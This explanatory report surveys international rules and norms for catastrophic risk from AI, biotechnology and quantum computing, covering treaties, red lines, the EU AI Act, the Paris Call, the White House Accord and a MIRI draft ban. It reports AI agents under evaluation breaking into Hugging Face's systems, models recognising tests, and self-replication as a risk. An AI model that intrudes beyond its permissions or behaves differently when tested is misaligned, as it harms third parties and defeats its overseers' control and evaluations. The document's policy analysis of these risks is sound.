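# International rules and norms for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to reduce catastrophic risk

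## The risks, the technologies and the kinds of international rule

International rules on dangerous technology are the treaties, declarations, technical standards and shared expectations through which states, and increasingly companies, try to prevent disasters that no country could contain alone. The best-known examples concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Much of the effort has gone into artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. Most commitments on AI so far are voluntary. Biotechnology and quantum computing raise related problems.

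Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or of a lasting breakdown of institutions across many countries. The term has no agreed legal meaning, and a statute that uses it may set a much lower bar. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for instance, counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

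### How a catastrophe could come about

The most familiar route to catastrophe is deliberate misuse, such as releasing a pathogen or using an AI system to attack a power grid. Accidents can also cause catastrophe without anyone intending harm, when a system fails where failure does serious harm. Loss of control is specific to AI and occurs when a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop.

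Loss of control and accidents call for different remedies. *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, published by Common Dreams, quotes a United Nations expert brief on this point. Greater competence usually makes a system that errs at random safer, but it may make a system more dangerous if its actions add up to a goal its users never wanted, because better planning also advances that goal.

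In a wider breakdown, technology shifts the balance of power between states, or between rulers and ruled, until war breaks out or a small group takes hold of power, with no single culprit or faulty machine to blame. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) describes how this could happen with nuclear weapons. Peace between nuclear powers depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If new sensors and faster missiles let one side find and hit all of the other's weapons, the weaker side has reason to launch at the first warning, and a false alarm can then start a war. Trager also worries about autonomous weapons because they need no human operators, so a government could use finely targeted violence at scale, including against its own population.

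These risks do not have to be likely to justify a rule. Trager gives the example of a 1 per cent yearly chance of destruction, which makes destruction almost certain over a thousand years. Over a single century, the chance is about 63 per cent.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the fullest current assessment of the risks from AI. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. By "systemic risks" it means the effects of widespread AI use on society, chiefly on jobs and human autonomy, whereas in the European Union's AI Act the term refers to the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

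Their evidence is strongest on cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use such systems. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, which they said would require a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity.

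That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025. In mid-2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that all three conditions had been present in a real system. But humans stopped the incident, and the panel does not predict severe loss of control. The panel also defines loss of control more broadly, to include cases where people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system, whereas Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two sources are not fully independent. Still, the incident shows that the behaviour is not limited to laboratory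 set-ups.

Bengio and colleagues are frank about where the evidence runs thin:

- On biological weapons, studies of how much AI helps real people are rare, expensive and legally constrained, and their results are mixed.
- On cyberattacks, a rise in recorded incidents may reflect AI assistance or simply better detection.
- On loss of control, nobody can yet say whether today's worrying behaviours will grow into something catastrophic, or at what level of capability precautions should become mandatory.

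Testing has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Governments face what has been called an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench useless rules but waiting for proof may leave societies exposed. The UN panel made much the same point in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The dilemma seems to be a reason to choose a legal form that lets governments tighten or relax rules without starting again.

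### Three technologies, three objects of regulation

AI can contribute to every route to catastrophe, because the same general-purpose system can write software, explain laboratory procedures and act on its own. A rule loses most of its effect if it arrives after a model has been published. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes large numbers of specialised chips, so regulators have few developers to monitor. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

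The catastrophic risk from biotechnology comes mainly from engineered pathogens, which could be released deliberately or escape from a laboratory. The relevant skills and tools have already spread. Trager notes that some high schools now teach gene-editing methods, and he contrasts the Cold War, when only a few heads of state could cause a global catastrophe, with a world in which many individuals may be able to. Making a pathogen still requires someone to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and, in many cases, order custom DNA from a company, and regulators can inspect each step. But if even a few DNA suppliers do not screen their orders, dangerous customers can use them to avoid the suppliers that do.

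A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects much of the world's communications, payments and software updates, though no publicly known machine can yet do so at the key sizes in common use. Mass harm would come indirectly, through stolen secrets or forged instructions to banks, hospitals and power grids. The machines look easy to control because they are rare, delicate and costly, and only a small number of organisations can build them. A rule about upgrading vulnerable systems may still be more useful, because their owners can switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography) without anyone's permission.

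Trager concludes from such contrasts that each technology needs its own solution. States can ban some technologies and limit others to a small group of states, as they did with nuclear weapons, and a few may need rules before they exist. He thinks a ban has value even if some states violate it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but the treaty still meant that scientists could not admit to such work. He also wants permanent international bodies to watch for the next technology, because he thinks starting over each time is too slow.

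### The kinds of rule, and one duty in each

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is backed by law. Legal and quasi-legal instruments give norms a definite form, and they usually build up in layers. *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (Kavanagh, 2019) describes the layers that govern cyberspace: existing international law, voluntary norms, technical protocols, national regulation and corporate self-regulation, with important parts in dispute.

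To see what the form changes, take one duty: a developer must test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and codes, that are not legally binding. Governments could declare that developers ought to test their models, or developers could promise to do so themselves. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Companies can make such promises quickly and revise them easily, and under a purely voluntary scheme each company picks the tests and judges the results.

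A declaration by 22 countries in September 2026 shows how general such texts can be. It said that AI must remain under human control and pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* calls what appears to be the same text an open letter, but the label makes no legal difference.

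Soft law can still spread widely. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, including that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly asked states to be guided by the norms, and regional bodies in Europe, Asia and the Americas endorsed them. But according to Kavanagh, many states do not appear to uphold them. The next expert group could not agree on a report, mainly because its members disagreed about international law.

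**A technical standard** specifies how to do or measure something. For the testing duty, it would specify which abilities to look for, how hard testers must try to draw them out, and who is qualified to test. The duty's usefulness depends on these details. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which outsiders gave a model better supporting software and drew out stronger hacking abilities than the pre-release tests had shown. A standard is binding only when a law, contract or government purchasing rule requires compliance.

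Under international law, a treaty binds the states that consent to it. An AI treaty might require each party to ensure that no developer in its territory releases a model above a given capability without independent evaluation. Several more steps would be needed before anyone actually tested a model.

1. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments sign it. Signature does not normally commit a state to the treaty's duties, though under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.
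2. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. In the United States the president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present.
3. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions in its own text, usually a minimum number of ratifications. This can take forever. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 and is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several have held out.
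4. Governments put the duty into national law. Some constitutions let courts apply certain treaty provisions directly, while Britain needs an Act of Parliament. A testing duty would need legislation almost anywhere, since companies run the tests and somebody has to appoint a regulator and set the penalties.

Before the last step, a company that skips its tests may have broken no law, even if its government has broken a treaty.

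A **framework convention** is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures, and leaves numerical limits to later agreements, called protocols. The ozone regime is the usual model. States agreed on a general convention in 1985, and in 1987 on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. The protocol's parties can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its list by a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification.

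For AI, the convention would commit states to cooperate on testing, and a protocol would name the abilities and thresholds. States could update these through a similar voting procedure as the science improved, which suits the evidence dilemma better than a fixed text. However, a state can join the convention and stay out of the protocol, as the United States did with the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

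Customary international law arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that never signed a treaty on the matter, unless they objected persistently while the rule was forming. Testing AI systems before release is far from being a customary rule. Developers test because of their own policies or, in a few places, national rules, and governments do not claim that international law requires it. Custom also usually forms too slowly for a technology that changes within months.

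Countries can get some of the effect of a treaty by passing matching laws at home. Trager thinks such reciprocal legislation will sometimes work better than an international agreement.

### Rules on applications and rules on models

Proposals for AI also differ in what they would regulate. Some would regulate applications, meaning what people use AI for. For example, a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon would apply whether the software is simple or sophisticated. Others would regulate the models that developers build, whatever their eventual use. Examples are the testing duty and a limit on the computing power used in training.

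Application rules target harmful uses directly. They can forbid a dangerous use of a model while leaving a hospital's use of the same model alone, and they do not depend on anyone measuring the model's abilities correctly. But they work only on people who obey them. A group planning a biological attack will not be deterred by a rule against using AI for biological attacks, and it may need only one capable model with weak safeguards. Model rules apply to the developer, who is easier to find, but they burden many harmless uses and rely on tests of ability that models are learning to recognise.

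Loss of control strengthens the case for rules on models, but it also reveals a gap in the testing duty. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during internal testing. A rule that applies only to the use of AI in, say, banking or policing would not have covered that, and a duty to test before release would not have required any precaution during the test. A rule aimed at this danger would have to apply earlier, while the developer is still training and testing the model.

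An option between these two positions is to regulate the setting in which a model runs. Bengio and colleagues say the factors that matter are how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. The UN panel likewise sees the problem moving from models to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A government could restrict an agent's internet access or its authority to move money without banning the application or limiting the underlying model.

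## Bans on certain uses of AI and duties on its developers

Governments usually write rules on AI applications as bans and rules on AI models as duties for developers. The strictest ban is a red line, which prohibits a use or behaviour of AI whatever its benefits. Regulators applying a red line cannot weigh harms against benefits case by case, so its effect depends almost entirely on its wording.

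The term "red lines" became common in AI policy after 22 September 2025, when Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed it at launch. They urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent body to carry them out. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

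The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested some candidates. Some are uses, such as mass surveillance or giving AI a role in nuclear warfare. Others are behaviours that an AI system should never engage in even if somebody asks, such as copying itself to new machines on its own. Governments can enforce a ban on a use by punishing the user, but a ban on a behaviour has to apply to the developer. Because no developer can currently guarantee that a model will never behave in a given way, such a ban probably becomes a duty to take precautions in practice.

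### How to write a red line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known bans on uses of AI now in force. The original text listed eight prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

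A red line has to settle which act it forbids, who must obey it, what intent or effect counts, and what the exceptions are. Article 5's ban on manipulation handles them as follows:

- The forbidden act is selling, supplying or using an AI system that works through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban does not cover building one in a laboratory.
- Companies and public bodies alike must obey it. Some other bans in Article 5 are narrower, and the one on live facial recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement.
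- The system must distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The effect is enough, so a regulator need not prove that the company wanted it.
- The manipulation ban lists no exceptions. By contrast, police may use live facial recognition to find a missing person, prevent an imminent threat to life or trace a suspect in a serious crime, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

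The biggest exemption is in Article 2, which excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, so the bans do not restrain member states' armed forces. The original eight bans also have little to do with catastrophic risk. They protect people from manipulation, discrimination and surveillance, and none of them mentions pathogens, nuclear weapons or loss of control. The Act instead addresses large-scale dangers through duties on the developers of the most capable models.

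Even with this much detail, the European Commission needed more than 100 pages of guidance to explain what the eight bans mean. Shorter texts have worse problems. Suppose that governments wanted to outlaw AI systems that spread by themselves, and agreed on this:

> AI systems must never replicate without human control.

The sentence is addressed to software, which has no legal duties, so nobody in particular can break it. "Replicate" could cover an ordinary online service that starts extra copies of a model when traffic rises. "Human control" might mean that a person approves each copy, or that a person could in theory pull the plug. And because there are no exceptions, a laboratory that tests whether a model can replicate would violate the rule by doing so. A more careful draft might read:

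No developer or operator of an AI model may, intentionally or not, cause or allow it to copy itself to a computer whose owner has not agreed to run it. Tests on computers cut off from outside networks are exempt if the developer notifies the regulator beforehand.

This version names the people responsible and lets the online service continue. The exemption covers only computers that are actually isolated, so a developer loses it if the isolation fails. This limit matters because the 2026 Hugging Face break-in began during a test.

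But the careful draft still has gaps. It does not cover a criminal who rents a thousand servers to run the model, because he has agreed to run it on them. It is also unclear whether a developer that publishes its weights has "allowed" whatever strangers later do with them. If a model escapes despite every reasonable precaution, a court would have to decide whether the developer "allowed" that too. If the answer depends on the precautions, somebody has to define which ones are reasonable, and the ban then relies on detailed duties for developers.

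### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a red line on military AI when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government described the understanding in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance.

The US–China statement on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and arguably nothing before it. If an AI system told a president that missiles were on their way and recommended a response, with ten minutes left to choose, a human would still make the decision, but the system would have largely shaped it. The United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment in 2022, when they promised human control over all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The US–China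 statement looks like an easy promise, since neither government had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine. It may still be useful, because each can now hold the other to its public position.

Autonomous weapons have led to far more negotiation but, so far, less agreement. Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that many military drones fall outside this definition because a human makes the targeting decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

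The law of armed conflict already requires armed forces that use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States that oppose a new treaty generally argue that this law is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees because it thinks commanders will struggle to follow these rules with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

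The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply because it depends on what the designers have set the weapon to look for. A ban on unpredictable weapons requires a way to measure predictability, and a weapon that behaves predictably on a test range may not do so in a crowded city.

States are discussing this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which has separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that these states can draft a precise ban. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but exempts blindness caused incidentally when armed forces use lasers for legitimate purposes such as rangefinding.

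On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed in Geneva to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will report to a meeting of the parties in 2028. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument and now have a mandate to develop the instrument itself, so the agreement goes slightly further than the two more years of talks that many reports described.

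However, Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) reports that the parties chose the word "elaboration" because some had refused "negotiation", and that the decision does not mention binding rules. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this option remained open.

In a committee of the General Assembly in October, a large majority of states, 163 according to the ICRC, backed a call for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to start them in Geneva. Their proposal failed because the convention's parties decide by consensus, which gives every party a veto, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

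Russia was the most visible obstacle, blocking formal sessions for much of the week by objecting to the presence of observers, including the EU. But two EU diplomats told reporters that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, and a Brazilian diplomat said some states were hiding behind Russia. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. In the final hours, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

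Companies can also prohibit certain uses of their AI in contracts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense asked the company to remove those terms. The dispute led Senator Adam Schiff to propose a bill that would turn them into law. Without such a law, the terms bind only customers that accept them, and a government that objects can look for another supplier.

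### Three texts on the duties of developers

The AI Act is the only one of the three main texts with legal force. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", by which it means a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

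The Act is a regional law, but it applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. An American company therefore has to meet these duties to sell in the EU, even though the United States has not agreed to them.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing is optional, but the underlying duties also apply to developers that don't sign. Google signed, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it meets the same requirements.

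The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is a political statement by national leaders. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026. The signatories call on companies to test their models and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

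Sources differ on how many countries signed. The launch list in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. dpa-AFX reported 22 countries for what appears to be the same declaration. That figure may include a later endorsement, or it may simply be a count of names.

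The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, after a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France had convened. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the French presidency presented it as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. However, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, had already published joint safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Paris Call is newer in that governments and companies signed the same text and accepted duties under it.

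More people attended the Paris meeting than signed. Macron put the number of participants at around 50 and said, in a post that NDTV (2026) translated, that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". The Canadian prime minister's office listed 20 signatories, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary took part, but none of the three countries is on that list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, probably by mistake. Japan's prime minister did support closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

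| Text | Who has accepted it, with the date | Notable absences | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Applies to every developer that places such a model on the EU market | None: there is no opt-out | Binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others by August 2025; xAI for the safety and security chapter only | Meta | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
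| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September 2026; 21 and the Commission on 22 September | United States, China, Britain and France, as of 23 September 2026 | Not binding |
| Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with 10 companies and 4 civil-society organisations, as of 10 November 2026 | United States, China, Google and Meta, at launch | Not binding |

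The table's absences for the Call for Control come from Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and those for the Paris Call come from BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Both texts remained open to new signatures.

The United States has long opposed the whole approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international efforts at centralised control of AI. On 22 September 2026, while other leaders were promoting the Call for Control, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

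Some critics agree that the Call for Control addresses a real problem but think it proposes the wrong remedy. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

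His argument is strong where a government has the law and the power to enforce it. The Commission, for example, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 without a new treaty. His argument is weaker for countries such as Kenya or Moldova, which signed the Call but have few means of their own to test a model or put pressure on a foreign developer. Governments can also pursue the two approaches together, though they have limited time and staff.

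### From risk assessment to shutdown

A developer's duties roughly follow the life of a model. In the **risk assessment**, the developer asks what harm the model could contribute to and decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU code, by far the most specific of the texts here, requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance, usually by what the model can do, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

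Letting each company set its own levels weakens the code, because two developers could find the same ability in their models and reach opposite conclusions while both complying. The Paris signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, which could narrow such differences once it exists.

**Testing before release** checks whether the model has the abilities that the assessment identified. For cyberattacks, testers might give the model a copy of a vulnerable network and see how far into it the model can get. They first need to disable the model's refusals of dangerous requests, because a refusal could hide an ability. The AI Act also requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

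The Call for Control uses stronger language, "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but addresses it to companies. A company can require its own staff to run such tests but cannot require its competitors to do so, and the Call never explicitly asks governments to pass a law that would. Hindustan Times notes that the Call also does not specify which capability thresholds would trigger action.

The AI Act goes somewhat further than requiring tests before release, because developers must assess risks from developing a model as well as from its sale and use. It is less clear how far this duty applies to a model that a developer keeps entirely for its own use.

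**Independent evaluation** means that qualified people who do not work for the developer test the model. They will find more if they can remove the safeguards and read the developer's own test results than if they can only type questions into a public chatbot. The Call for Control asks for "sufficient access", and the Paris developers promised to facilitate evaluation by qualified independent experts. Neither the request nor the promise specifies who selects the evaluators, who pays them or what happens if they object to a release.

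The AI Act does not require outside evaluators, but the code does, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter a lot while few organisations can do this work. Even a very unfavourable evaluation would not automatically stop a release, because the EU does not license models in advance. The code's signatories send the Commission a report, and the Commission can step in if it is dissatisfied.

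**Publishing results** lets governments, customers and rival researchers check a company's claims. It can also help attackers, since a detailed account of how a model got around a security system is close to a set of instructions. The Paris signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A standard format would make results easier to compare, because companies now describe their tests in different ways. But if developers alone decide what counts as sensitive, they can keep embarrassing results out of the repository.

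Under the EU code, developers give the Commission the full report and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. This keeps dangerous details confidential, but it requires the public to trust the regulator.

A **means of shutdown** lets the developer stop a model that is causing harm. When the model runs only on the developer's computers, shutdown mostly means cutting off users, cancelling the passwords and permissions that agents hold, and ending running programs. Shutdown is harder when an agent has started programs on other people's machines. Practising it regularly therefore seems as important as having the means to do it.

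Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to establish ways to interrupt their systems. Some can keep this promise for only part of their business. Mistral AI publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face distributes models made by others, so neither can switch off copies that users have downloaded. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this does not retrieve those copies. The Call for Control says AI must remain under human control but does not mention shutdown.

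In the Paris text, governments also promise to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Liability could eventually help enforce the other duties, since a developer that skipped its tests would find it harder to defend itself in court. But the French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews notes. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

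### The White House Accord and the case for self-regulation

The United States chose a different route. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. It is one page long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

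1. It monitors its models during training and deployment, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

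One argument for self-regulation is that it is faster than legislation. The EU took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law, and models changed greatly in that time. Companies also know their own systems best and can revise a control within days when a model does something unexpected. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to the law firm briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026).

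The Accord also has two practical advantages. Google and Meta both signed it, although Meta had refused the EU code and neither company was on the Paris list at launch. Its first layer covers training as well as deployment and expressly includes unintended hacking, so it comes closer to addressing the Hugging Face problem than a promise to test before release does.

The main objection to the Accord is that nothing enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the law firm Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism. The firm also reports doubts about how strict and clear the controls are, and notes that they do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

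Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing for its external audits. Under the Accord's wording, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve weak controls because they work as designed. An independent evaluation of the model would instead test whether the model is dangerous.

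Defenders can reply that the Accord is a first step. According to its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Testing a rule in practice before making it law is sensible, especially when nobody yet knows which controls work. But this wording doesn't commit anyone to codifying the steps, and only Congress can pass a federal statute. Congress might also just copy whatever the companies had found convenient.

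One possible halfway point is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body through which an industry sets and enforces its own standards. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, may allow AI companies to create one, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. In American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine or expel stockbroking firms. The law requires most of these firms to belong to it, so expulsion can end a business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Without similar legal backing, an AI body could expel a company that broke its rules, but the company could carry on as before.

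Existing law may give the Accord a little force in the meantime. Breaking a public promise can count as a deceptive practice under US consumer law, and the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Arnold & Porter, adds that voluntary commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then ask why a developer had no external auditor when six of its largest competitors did. Both routes are uncertain, though. It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and lawsuits over careless conduct usually begin after the damage is done, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

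The original page gave readers little way to check whether a company had kept its word, but the administration has since added some dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

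The auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check, which is a little odd. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Unless the companies choose to publish them, outsiders will be able to confirm that each company has hired an auditor, but not whether its controls work.

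## Limits on building more capable AI, and how they would be checked

The AI Act, the Paris Call and the White House Accord all let a developer build a more capable model if it takes precautions. Some researchers think no precaution available today is good enough and want states to cap or halt development. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

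One of the most detailed plans for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

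### The MIRI draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit others. Any country could join the treaty, but the council would decide by consensus, so each council member would have a veto. A technical body with its own staff would run the system from day to day.

The draft sorts training runs by their total amount of calculation, in FLOP:

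- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval, whichever country the training takes place in.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement is banned above 10^23 FLOP.

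The ban starts at 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using all of these models, so most users would notice only that the products had stopped improving. The technical body could allow exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

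The draft controls AI chips so that its training limits can be enforced. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. That deadline looks unrealistic, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect finding the clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years.

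Governments would also have to ban or monitor some research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. I suspect nobody could draw that boundary cleanly, since a training method invented for medical images may also work for language models.

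If a country broke the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. These actions could also target countries that never joined, or that had left after the required 12 months' notice.

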